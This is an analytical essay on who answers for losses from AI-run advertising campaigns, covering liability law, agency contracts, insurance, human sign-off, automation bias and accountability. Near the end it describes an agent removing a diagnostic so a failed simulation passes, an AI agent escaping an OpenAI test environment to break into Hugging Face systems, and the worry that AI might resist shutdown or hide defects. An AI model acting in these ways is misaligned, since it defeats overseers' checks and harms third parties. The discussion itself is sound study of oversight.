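The retailer's claim under the directive would fail for several reasons. The directive compensates people, and the retailer is a company. It covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. The retailer would also struggle to show a defect. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, explain that the directive defines a defect as a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect. They doubt that even a diagnostic program that misses a lesion would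 always count as defective, because one could describe the miss as poor performance rather than a safety problem. Software that wastes an advertising budget is a much clearer case of poor performance, and in the retailer's campaign the software even met its target.

The customer who paid $10 extra for the shirt could not claim under the directive either, because that loss is also purely financial. Both would have to rely on contract, negligence or consumer law. This limit seems defensible, because a business can negotiate a contract about its profits or decline to take part, while somebody injured by a faulty machine often had no dealings with its maker.

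### Failing to use a better tool

A professional can also breach the duty of care by avoiding AI. The Taskforce gave the example of a solicitor who fails to suggest AI-assisted review of a very large set of documents. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* discusses further examples involving a radiologist and an auditor. In each case, the test is whether a reasonable professional in that field would have used the tool in those circumstances. Foley & Lardner report that, according to Formal Opinion 512, lawyers may eventually have to use generative AI.

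An agency that set every bid by hand could be negligent if competent agencies no longer worked that way. The client would still have to prove that automation would have done better, and the platform's reported return would be poor evidence of that. A tool can also be better on average but wrong for a particular client. For example, a shop with three sales a month gives the bidding software very little data to learn from.

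In the retailer's case, the better tool was a conversion lift study. The minimum spending for these studies has fallen, so an agency cannot so easily say that testing is only for large advertisers. The agency used AI to spend the money but did not use the available method to check whether the spending worked. If the retailer sued, this failure to test would probably be a stronger complaint than the use of automation itself.

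Liability rules can also encourage professionals to defer to software too readily. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor using a diagnostic system that gives no reasons. Suppose an error can cost the doctor *L* in damages. A doctor who overrules the system and turns out to be wrong pays all of it. If the doctor follows the system and both are wrong, the doctor pays only a share *s*, because some of the liability falls on the manufacturer. If the system is right with probability *p*, the expected costs are

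- *p* × *L* for overruling it
- (1 − *p*) × *s* × *L* for following it.

Following the system is cheaper for the doctor whenever *p* is greater than *s* ÷ (1 + *s*). If the doctor would pay a quarter of the damages, that threshold is 20%, so a doctor who cared only about liability would follow a system that was wrong three times out of four.

The model leaves out conscience, reputation and the doctor's own evidence about the patient. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that regulators would be unlikely to approve such a bad system. Still, an agency faces a similar temptation to accept a platform's recommended setting. If the setting fails, the agency can say that it followed Google's advice, but if it switches the setting off and sales fall, the client can blame only the agency. Courts could reduce this temptation by asking why the agency accepted the recommendation and giving little weight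 to the fact that it came from the platform.

### AI clauses in agency contracts

The client and the agency can settle many of these questions in advance. Freshfields (2026) reports that the Taskforce regards contract as the primary basis for allocating liability for AI. Trade bodies in the United States and Britain have published model terms, which tend to favour the side that wrote them.

The ANA (2023) media-buying template requires an agency to get the advertiser's consent before using any AI application in its services. Read literally, this would cover almost every campaign, because ordinary automated bidding uses AI. The agencies' trade body, the 4As, calls the template's current version complex and one-sided, and says its members do not recognise it as an industry standard. In the 4As' *Brands add AI restrictions to agency contracts*, its executive Ashwini Karandikar distinguishes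 generative tools that create adverts from the machine learning that agencies already use widely to target and measure them.

That distinction is sensible for contracts about copyright or image rights. It would have done little for the retailer, whose larger loss involved the kind of AI that Karandikar considers routine. Performance Max also combines both kinds in one product, so a client that consents to automated bidding may not realise that the same campaign can write headlines.

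In 2025 the ANA added a separate "AI Rider" for creative work. According to AdExchanger's *Inside The ANA's New Legal Gen AI Template For Advertisers And Agencies*, the rider requires agencies to disclose their use of AI and provide some human oversight, and requires clients to acknowledge that the output may contain errors. That acknowledgement makes it harder for a client to complain merely because an error occurred, but it should not excuse an agency that never looked for errors. The rider also bars AI from "high-risk uses" such as employment, housing and health care, but leaves the parties to define them.

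In *AI Speeds Things Up — for Lawyers to Slow Them Down Again*, Wlach, who represents agencies, objects more to the rider's length, over 3,000 words, than to its bias. Wlach argues that existing clauses on data, intellectual property and compliance already apply to AI, and that the new issues need only a few sentences. This seems mostly right. One sentence naming who must approve generated claims would have helped the retailer more than several pages about AI in general.

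British advertisers have made similar changes. *Generative AI supplemental agreement and guidance* (2024), from the UK advertisers' trade body ISBA, offered terms to add to ISBA's standard media contract. ISBA refined the AI provisions in a new version of that contract in 2025. Lewis Silkin's *New industry template for creative services framework agreement launched* (2025) reports that ISBA and the IPA, the British agencies' trade body, added generative AI clauses to their joint template. Because the two bodies produce the template together, its terms had to be acceptable to both.

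More recent advice is that agencies should give clients evidence as well as seek their consent. Digiday's *Agency AI pitches are starting to face harder questions* describes a June 2026 report by the consultancy 3C Ventures on the AI platforms that agencies themselves sell. 3C Ventures urges advertisers to demand a proof of concept and an explanation of where AI makes decisions and where it only gives recommendations. A retailer could apply the same advice to Google's software by requiring its agency to state the assumptions behind each target, test for incremental sales before spending more than an agreed amount, and keep text generation off until a named person has approved it.

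### Whether the agency's insurer would pay

A successful claim is worth little if the agency cannot pay it. Professional indemnity insurance covers firms against negligence claims, but many policies were written before generative AI became common. Clyde & Co and Browne Jacobson both urge insurers to review how their policy wording deals with it. Some American insurers have begun to exclude claims arising from AI.

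A broad exclusion could remove much of the protection an advertising agency pays for. Suppose a policy excludes any claim "arising from the use of artificial intelligence", and the retailer demands $32,000 because of the bad advice about the target. The insurer would say that the money was lost in an AI-run campaign. The agency would answer that a person gave the advice and could have made the same mistake when people set bids by hand. The agency has the better argument about what went wrong, but it could still lose because "arising from" can be read broadly. It would almost certainly lose a dispute over the headline, because software wrote the text.

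Hughes-Williams and Brain expect insurers to ask professional firms how they use AI and what checks they have in place. An agency should answer carefully, because if it says a person reviews all generated text and nobody does, the insurer may have grounds to refuse a claim the policy would otherwise have covered. A client that relies on the agency's insurance should ask to see the exclusions before the campaign starts, or it may end up suing a small firm with no cover and few assets.

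## Whether human sign-off gives control or only someone to blame

A sign-off is a named person's approval of a recommendation or action before it takes effect. An agency describes one when it tells its insurer that a person reviews all generated text. Google's terms also require its customers to review what the software makes. A sign-off may stop a false headline or only record who failed to stop it, and the approval log can look the same in both cases.

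### Two conditions for meaningful control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where people demanded it but struggled to define it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that every outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) states the second condition more strictly, requiring that this person understand what the system can do and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

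Neither condition requires anyone to approve individual actions. *Meaningful human control* (2021) compares tracking to the mercury in a thermometer, which rises and falls with the room's temperature. Nobody has to approve each movement of the mercury. A person could also press "approve" a hundred times a day on a system that responds to none of their reasons.

The retailer's software followed its target return of 4 exactly, but the retailer wanted that return only as a means to profit, and the campaign lost $40,000. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* discusses a similar example from the philosopher Giulio Mecacci, in which a self-driving car responds well to immediate reasons, such as a pedestrian in the road, but not to the driver's larger plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

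The drug company Bayer seems to have had this problem with advertising. Glenniss Richards, who runs its digital media buying, told a conference in May 2026 that a bot would favour the data providers with the longest record of results. Her team wanted to try new partners, but the money was not reaching them (Digiday, 2026). The bot was following one of Bayer's reasons, which was to get good returns, but missing another, which was to spend some money on finding out how new partners would perform.

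Philosophers disagree about whose reasons a system should follow, and what kind of reasons. Suppose the retailer's owner cares only about seeing a high number in the monthly report. The campaign responded perfectly to that wish, yet it would be odd to say that the owner had it under control. This supports the view that the system should follow the reasons people ought to act on, and not just those that move them. But *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that if some of those reasons apply to everybody, following them does not make a system answer to anyone in particular. Everybody has reason to want a true headline, so a generator that wrote only true ones would not show whether the retailer, the agency or the platform was in control.

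That depends on tracing, and a name in an approval log meets only the weaker version of it. Under the stricter version, the account manager who approved the cotton headline must have known what kinds of mistakes the generator makes. For the $40,000, somebody must have understood that reported sales and incremental sales can differ. The agency should have had such a person, but nothing in the invented case shows that it did.

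### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the idea to people who had only limited control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's two original cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Somebody had left other valves shut after a test two days earlier, which blocked the emergency supply, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level. They concluded from indirect readings that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium melted. Early headlines blamed human error and gave less prominence to the control room's poor design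 and the managers' decision to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

The other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. At the steepest angles the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so it came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on this plane.

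Elish notes that under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be at fault under those rules. A contract that makes the customer review every generated advert has a similar effect, because any false advert that runs counts as a failure of review.

The operators in both accidents made serious mistakes, which Elish does not deny. Her evidence is mostly press coverage and official reports, chiefly American, which show how people talked about blame but do not measure it. To judge whether someone is a crumple zone, it is useful to ask whether their share of the blame is far larger than their share of the control. An account manager who had plenty of time but never opened the list of generated adverts neglected the job and is not a crumple zone.

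The technicians who operated the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses, largely escaped blame. They could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned except from patients' reports of pain, and investigators had already spent months finding the software error by the time the press took an interest. Likewise, if nobody at the agency could have seen the headline before it ran, people will look at the generator or at the decision to use it. An approval button creates a record that somebody saw the headline and let it through. A sign-off that gives the account manager no real power can therefore create a crumple zone that did not exist before.

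### Almost 17 hours of checking

Whether the account manager has real power depends partly on time. If a busy account produces 2,000 variants of its adverts a month and each takes 30 seconds to check, checking them all takes 16 hours and 40 minutes. One person could do that for one client, but thirty accounts of that size would take 500 hours a month, and a full-time employee works about 160. A manager who did nothing else would have less than ten seconds for each variant.

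At 30 seconds each, reviewing the nearly 70 million assets that Google reported for the last quarter of 2025 would take about 583,000 hours, or roughly 1,200 people working full time for three months. The whole industry could conceivably supply that many reviewers, but the work is spread across many accounts, and PPC Land observes that much of the advertising runs without a person individually approving it.

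Thirty seconds is also more than enough time to check some adverts and too little for others. A reviewer can notice a clumsy phrase in that time but can't find out from the retailer's supplier how much of a shirt is recycled cotton.

If the variants are combinations of the same parts, a reviewer can check the parts instead of every advert. Twenty headlines, five descriptions and 20 pictures make 2,000 adverts, but a reviewer can check the 45 parts in under 23 minutes. This would catch the claim "100% recycled cotton" but miss a false combination, such as the half-price line for shirts under the photograph of a full-price coat.

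### Approvals, limits, samples and audits

An agency can read some of the variants instead of all or none. If one in 200 is false, as in the earlier examples, ten of the 2,000 are false. The table compares four ways of dealing with them, assuming that the reviewer recognises any false claim they read.

| Method | Reading time each month | What happens to the ten false variants |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every variant before it runs | 16 hours 40 minutes | None of them runs |
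| Read a random 200 before launch | 1 hour 40 minutes | The reviewer finds one on average, and none about a third of the time |
| Audit every variant after the month ends | 16 hours 40 minutes | All of them run, but the client can correct them |
| Turn off text generation for products with factual claims | None | The software never writes the ones about those products |

Checking a sample catches few of the false variants, but it is a good way to detect that the generator is producing them. If the agency turns the generator off as soon as it finds one false variant, less than two hours of reading gives it about a 65% chance of stopping all ten. An audit takes as much work as full approval and comes too late to protect the first customers, but it can reveal patterns that nobody would notice one advert at a time, such as exaggeration only in claims about fabrics.

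The last method is a hard limit, such as a spending cap in the platform that buys the adverts. *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts such a cap with telling an AI agent to keep to the budget, which is only a request. The cap still works when the agent misreads its instructions.

A spending cap limits the size of a loss but doesn't identify its cause. The retailer's campaign spent the $100,000 it was allowed, so a cap at that figure would have changed nothing. Capping spending at $20,000 until somebody had measured the incremental sales would have limited the loss to $8,000. For that to work, a person would have to know why $20,000 was the right figure.

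Large advertisers and agencies say they combine these methods and emphasise approval. Bayer caps spending and requires people to sign off on any change an AI agent recommends. Emily Proctor of the agency OMD said in May that agents might start making campaign optimisation decisions later in the year, but that a human would still need to sign off on the work. Elizabeth Harden of WPP Media went further on a panel that Brinsa describes, saying that humans should be in the loop for every task. She described a process in which one agent builds the campaign, a second checks it, and a person who understands the objectives gives final approval.

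These are statements of policy from people with a professional interest in sounding careful. None of them includes the figures that would show whether the approvals matter, such as how many changes a person reviews per hour or how many they refuse. Brinsa, a consultant, proposes testing Harden's arrangement by checking whether the campaign can go live before the human approves it. Brinsa would also want the system to require new approval after any material change. Otherwise an agency could approve one headline and later run another that nobody had approved.

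Marketers seem nearly as comfortable with AI that acts within set rules as with AI that needs human approval. In *Only 6% of marketers act on in-platform AI recommendations, StackAdapt finds*, Rijo (2026) reports a survey of 500 marketing professionals conducted for an advertising technology company. Some 89% accepted AI that prepares actions for human approval, 78% accepted AI that acts within rules set by people, and 50% accepted AI that acts on its own once it has proved its performance. Rijo takes the drop to 50% as a sign that people worry about who will answer for the outcome. That is plausible, but the question covered only how comfortable they were, not their reasons.

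### What people miss when a machine is helping

Reviewers also have to pay attention. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. It leads to omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction from the machine.

In experiments for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka tested whether people catch the mistakes of an automated aid. *Automation* describes one in which 80 students flew simulated flights, watching gauges and a map and pressing buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an aid that announced the events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the gauges were always right but the aid was not. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while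 students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct information was on the same screen.

The aid was still worth having, because students who used it responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it. An agency that uses a second AI agent to flag doubtful headlines may likewise catch more errors overall, but its staff will probably check the headlines it doesn't flag less carefully.

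The students who had the aid relied on it even though they underrated it. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Excessive faith in the machine therefore does not seem to explain the result, and a notice that "AI can make mistakes" may not do much good, since these students already believed that.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several obvious remedies. Some students worked in pairs, some were told to verify every instruction from the aid, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. None of these measures significantly reduced either kind of error. Teaching students about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omission errors. Because the second person in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, the experiment is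 a better test of review by a busy colleague than by an attentive one.

Making people answer for their performance may work better. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students made fewer errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect from imposing accountability on professional pilots, though pilots who already felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more. The researchers made that comparison after the experiment, so it may only show that careful pilots also feel accountable. Perhaps professionals already expect to answer for their mistakes, so an extra reminder adds little. If so, putting the account manager's name on a form would make the manager easier to blame but not much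 more vigilant.

Research on newer systems suggests that the problem persists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and says the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people earn money for accuracy. This matters for sign-off because "I don't know" is often the right answer. An account manager cannot tell from a screen what a shirt contains, and a form with only "approve" and "reject" buttons gives them no way to say so.

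However, experts may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies but not in four others, all of which gave experts tasks from their own field. Where studies with experts on realistic tasks did find the bias, it was much weaker. Many of the remaining studies paid online workers to judge matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and those workers had reason to hurry.

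Marketers may also be more sceptical than Skitka's students. In the survey Rijo reports, only 6% said they almost always act on the recommendations inside advertising platforms, and 42% said they ignore some because they seem generic or irrelevant. But ignoring an optional suggestion takes no effort, whereas with 2,000 adverts awaiting approval, it is easier to approve them all than to check each one.

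### Why it can pay to have a person in between

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured how delegation changes whom people punish. Students in Zurich played in groups of four with 20 points to share. The first player could give everybody five points, choose an unfair split of nine each for the first and second players and one each for the other two, or delegate the choice to the second player. Afterwards, one of the two disadvantaged players could give up a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

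First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, they lost only 1.31 points on average, while the second player lost 3.96. First players appear to have anticipated this, since 56% of them delegated the choice when punishment was possible, compared with 17% when it was not.

In another version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. First players who used the die and got the unfair result lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for those who chose it directly. Delegating to a device with no intentions thus reduced the blame on them, but much less than delegating to a person did.

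Software that picks audiences and writes headlines is more like the die than like the second player, though people design it and can foresee some of what it does. If the comparison holds, a company that wants to avoid blame has a reason to keep a human between itself and the software. Some firms openly supply people to take the blame. Bartling and Fischbacher quote one that supplies temporary executives to make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leadership stays untainted. The same protection may be part of why a client values its agency, and why an agency values its account manager.

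The second players, however, had a free choice and profited from the unfair split, so it was reasonable to punish them, and they were not crumple zones. The experiment shows that people tend to blame whoever chose last. An account manager with ten seconds per advert appears to choose last but has far less freedom than the second players.

Experiments with mock jurors show that an AI's findings can affect how much people blame a professional who works with it. In one, participants read about a radiologist who was sued after missing a brain bleed. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025), 72.9% sided with the patient when an AI system had detected the bleed, compared with 50.0% when the AI had also missed it and 56.3% when no AI was involved. The last two figures were not significantly different. Brown University's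 *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) calls the added blame for missing something the AI had found an "AI penalty".

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. A professional who expects this reaction has an incentive to agree with the software, which makes the review less independent. Information about the software's mistakes can reduce the blame. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often the AI wrongly reported a scan as clear, the share siding with the patient fell to 34.0%. An agency that knew its text generator's error rate could use the figure in its defence, although a client might ask why it had not mentioned the figure before.

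A later experiment varied only the radiologist's procedure. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who saw no bleed in a scan that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. 53% thought so when the radiologist looked both before and after.

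People have good reason to form an opinion before seeing a machine's output, and an account manager could write down a sensible target before opening the platform's recommendation. But in this experiment the second reading led to the same wrong diagnosis, and participants still blamed the radiologist less. Firms could therefore adopt a review procedure because it protects them in court, whether or not it catches errors.

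### Approving a goal without approving the means

A person who sets a goal for a machine may get something they would not have explicitly asked for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a die-rolling task. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned as many cents as the number reported for each roll, so they could cheat by reporting higher numbers. In the first study, which had 597 participants, 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest.

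The others delegated the reporting to a machine. Of those who had to tell it exactly what to report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. Of those who chose example data to train it, about half did. The last group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy. A second study with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

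The dial resembles the target return on ad spend because a person sets the desired result and leaves the method to the software. In the experiment, however, profit could be raised only through dishonesty, whereas a campaign can usually reach a higher return honestly, for instance by showing fewer adverts to people who never buy. Köbis and colleagues also counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, so the honest 15% excludes anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from it. Still, an agency that raises the target from 4 to 6.7 and leaves text generation on has asked for more sales per dollar without saying what the adverts may claim, so approving the new target is a much weaker check than approving the headlines.

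In a further study, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, either for a human or for an AI model such as GPT-4. There was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. But when the instructions called for full cheating, the machines overwhelmingly complied, while about half of the humans refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. Newer models may behave better than the ones in this study. Still, a client who replaces a copywriter with software may lose a person who might object. Of the safeguards tested, explicit prohibitions written for the particular task most reduced the machines' compliance with requests to cheat. This supports giving the generator a specific rule about fabric claims instead of a general request to be truthful.

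### From the laboratory to the agency

None of these experiments studied advertising professionals at work. Skitka's students flew simulated flights for course credit, and the people rolling dice could gain a few cents each time. An account manager has a salary and a reputation to protect and a client who may call, which ought to make the manager more careful than a student. Knowledge of the trade should help too.

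Other differences point the opposite way. The students had only a few sessions, while an account manager has a constant queue. The students' aid made a mistake in about one event in eight, counting both kinds, while the imagined text generator makes one in 200. Staying alert for such rare mistakes is probably harder. The agency also earns more when campaigns launch on time, and none of the experiments included pressure from a boss to meet a deadline.

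The experiments are therefore good evidence that such effects exist but poor evidence of their size in an agency. Skitka's figures don't establish that account managers miss 40% of false headlines. An agency can measure its own miss rate by planting false headlines in the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

### When sign-off is more than a formality

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight often make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable because somebody is nominally in charge. Green would instead require a public body to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed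 oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm.

One reply is that Green's first criticism is too sweeping. Experts show less automation bias on their own kind of task, and Skitka's training reduced one type of error. Another is that a flawed reviewer may be better than none. If the account manager catches six of ten false headlines, customers see four instead of ten. This second reply is true, but it answers only the first criticism. If the promise of human review persuades the agency to switch on a generator it would otherwise have left off, customers see four false headlines instead of none.

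Green was writing about governments, and a resident cannot change governments as easily as a retailer can change agencies. Public review also has no obvious equivalent in a private contract. But the demand for evidence applies well to agencies too. An agency that charges for human review should be able to show a client what the review has caught.

From all this one can put together some conditions for a sign-off that gives real control:

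- The system cannot act until the reviewer approves, and it asks again after a material change.
- The reviewer can refuse, or say "I don't know", without suffering for it when a launch is late.
- The reviewer sees the reasons for the proposal and has some evidence that did not come from the system that made it.
- The workload leaves enough time for each decision, including the difficult ones.
- Somebody regularly tests whether the review catches errors, and changes it if it doesn't.

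Few agencies could meet these conditions for 2,000 variants in each of thirty accounts, so it makes sense to keep sign-off for a few decisions and use hard limits and samples for the rest. In the retailer's case, someone at the agency would approve the target each month. The assumed share of incremental sales would be written beside the target, and the approver could compare that share with the retailer's own customer records. The retailer would sign the list of permitted fabric claims suggested earlier, text generation would stay off for products not on the list, and the account manager would read a sample of 200 variants before launch.

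Reviewing even those samples at 30 seconds per variant would take the manager 50 hours a month across thirty accounts. Whoever assigns the accounts decides whether the manager has that time, and should sign for that decision too.

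## Why answering for a recommendation may stay a human role

An IBM training course in 1979 reportedly taught that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. The claim comes from a page that has circulated online since 2017. The argument is worth examining whoever wrote it, but there is little evidence of where the page came from. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces it to a Twitter user who later reported that a flood had destroyed the original. IBM's archivist searched several times without finding a copy, though branch offices often produced material that nobody archived. IBM's website nevertheless quotes the line as coming from a 1979 training manual, at the top of an article by Bonderud, *AI decision-making*.

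The argument also needs the premise that whoever makes a management decision must be someone others can hold to account. Goetze defends a similar premise in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA. A loan applicant dealing with a human adviser can ask for the reasons, point out that the adviser forgot a special offer for students, and complain to a supervisor or regulator if the answer is poor. A program with no field for student status cannot take that point into account. This part of the example is dated, since a modern AI assistant can respond to almost anything a client types, but blaming the program is still useless.

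Even with the extra premise, the IBM rule forbids too much. A retailer can sensibly let software make thousands of small decisions if somebody answers for the choice to use it. A more modest argument about professional advice has four steps:

1. A client who cannot judge advice alone needs an adviser who gives reasons, answers questions and has something to lose.
2. Present software owns nothing, and nobody can sanction it.
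3. The platform promises no results and profits when clients spend, so it cannot be that adviser.
4. Therefore a person or a firm must stand behind the advice.

### Why the adviser needs something to lose

Economists call expert advice a credence good because buyers often cannot judge its quality even after using it. The clothing retailer, for example, received a report showing that its losing campaign had met its target.

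A detailed strategy document used to give clients some reassurance because it took a lot of work to write, especially for someone who did not understand the subject. Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, argues that generative AI destroys this signal by making persuasive documents almost effortless to produce, and that a promise to pay for failure can replace it. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy that could benefit from this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound within its limits. Suppose an agency promises to pay $32,000 if its advice proves negligent. A competent agency that fails one client in 20 expects to pay $1,600 per client. A careless agency that fails one in four expects to pay $8,000, so it has much more reason not to make the promise.

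The promise is worth less if failures are hard to prove. If the retailer could prove only half of them, the agency would have to promise $64,000 to cover a $32,000 loss on average. An American court might refuse to enforce a sum so far above the loss, and a small agency might not have the money.

Future business can have the same effect as a formal promise. Suppose the agency expects $120,000 in fees from the retailer over the next year and could gain $8,000 by skipping the test for incremental sales and giving the account less attention. Let *p* be the chance that the retailer discovers the carelessness, *L* the fees the agency would then lose, and *G* the gain from cutting corners. Careful advice pays when

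*p* × *L* > *G*.

With a 25% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $30,000, which is more than the agency saves by cutting corners. With a 5% chance, the expected loss is only $6,000, and the agency comes out $2,000 ahead on average by being careless. The break-even chance is about 6.7%, or one in 15.

The chance of discovery may matter more than the size of the penalty. A retailer that relies on the platform's report will probably never discover a lapse, however angry it would be if it did. If it paid someone else to test the campaign in one randomly chosen quarter of each year, it would have about a 25% chance of catching a lapse confined to a single quarter.

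The formula also assumes that careful agencies keep their clients. Suppose the retailer dismisses an agency whenever sales fall, which happens 25% of the time with careless advice and 20% with careful advice. Being careful then reduces the chance of dismissal by only five percentage points, which is worth $6,000, and the agency again does better by giving careless advice. Asking for reasons helps because it gives the client some chance of distinguishing a bad decision from bad luck.

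An adviser who expects to lose the client anyway has little at stake. If only one month's fee of $10,000 remains, the chance of discovery has to exceed 80% for the risk of losing that fee to deter dishonest advice. Conscience and professional pride keep many advisers honest even then, but a new client cannot see either.

### Whether software could have something to lose

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) points out that an AI system has no career or professional standing to protect. Engineers can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off after a failure, but that possibility gives it no personal stake when it acts. In the formula, *L* is zero, so even the certainty of discovery would not deter it.

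DeBardeleben gives the example of an AI agent told to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the program finish by loosening a tolerance or removing the diagnostic that revealed the problem. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk their reputation. The agent may predict every technical consequence of the change and still make it, because it would not suffer those consequences itself.

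In July 2026, an AI agent escaped its test environment during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took roughly 17,600 actions over several days without a person directing each one. DeBardeleben rejects the claim that the model "went rogue", because OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced exploitation, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. OpenAI had to account for those choices.

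One reply is that advisers don't have to fear ruin to give good advice. A calculator has no reputation, and people trust it because they can check it. If years of testing showed that a program set better targets than human advisers, a client would be foolish to choose a human just because the human could be ruined. This reply seems right, and it limits the argument to advice that clients cannot check well. Bauer makes a similar exception for work that can be verified mechanically, such as reconciling accounts. Comparing a generated fabric claim with an approved list is close to that kind of work, but deciding how much a retailer should risk on new customers is not.

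Future systems might also have something to lose. A developer could give an agent a deposit that it would forfeit after giving bad advice, and train it to protect the deposit. DeBardeleben allows that something like deterrence is possible in principle, but worries that an AI system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects. This suggests that giving software something to lose could make it more dangerous before it made it more trustworthy. It doesn't prove that software could never be accountable, since people with careers hide mistakes too.

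Meanwhile, someone else can answer for the software. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines accountability much as Bovens does and thinks today's AI too often fails to meet that definition. The remedy is to direct questions about the system to a responsible party, which improves the system because it fears sanctions.

### The platform as adviser

The platform is the obvious candidate to answer for a recommendation because it knows its own software better than any agency does. But it has a conflict of interest, since it also sells the advertising, runs the auction and reports the results.

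Poulain gives a recent example in *Google’s Bidding Change Proves Agentic Advertising Has An Agency Problem*. Google changed its bidding so that campaigns limited by their budget move closer to the target the advertiser entered, even if they had been doing better. A campaign with a target of $10 per purchase that had been paying $5 would drift towards $10 unless the advertiser changed the target. Google announced the change in advance and said it expected this result.

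To see what the change could cost, suppose the retailer's campaign has a target return of 4 but the software has been achieving 5, and half the sales are incremental as before. On a budget of $100,000 a month, the campaign loses $25,000. If the return falls to 4, it loses $40,000. The platform would report a return of 5 as better than the target and a return of 4 as on target, and neither report would show the loss.

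It is less clear that Google is doing this to make more money, since it receives $100,000 in both cases. It could still gain if higher bids raise prices for other advertisers, or if the retailer increases its budget to recover the lost sales. Poulain reports that Google sees consistent results as good for advertisers, and some advertisers want to buy as many sales as they can at a stated price. The advertiser could lower the target, but somebody has to read the announcement, understand what it means for this client, and act before the money is spent.

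Google also has a long-term interest in profitable clients, since a retailer that goes bankrupt stops buying adverts. The incentive condition therefore applies to Google too, but it is weakened by the low chance that clients will discover bad advice, because they judge the platform largely by its own figures. The retailer also spends only $1.2 million a year, while Google earned $81.6 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to exchange4media's *If AI runs the campaign, who owns the mistake?* (2026). Probably nobody's job at Google depends on whether this client makes a profit.

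Agencies have conflicts of interest too. Poulain, an executive at the agency Goodway Group, argues that no agency can claim independence while it passes on platform recommendations, relies on platform-reported sales or earns more when clients spend more. By that standard, the retailer's agency was not independent. The platform's conflict is therefore a reason for a client to look for another adviser, but not a reason to choose any particular agency.

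### Who should judge the results

At a May 2026 meeting of the Agentic Advertising Organization, a body concerned with AI agents in advertising, participants debated who would answer for the consequences when agents fail. Digiday reports that a spokesperson for one workshop group summed up the prevailing view as "An agent shouldn't evaluate its own work."

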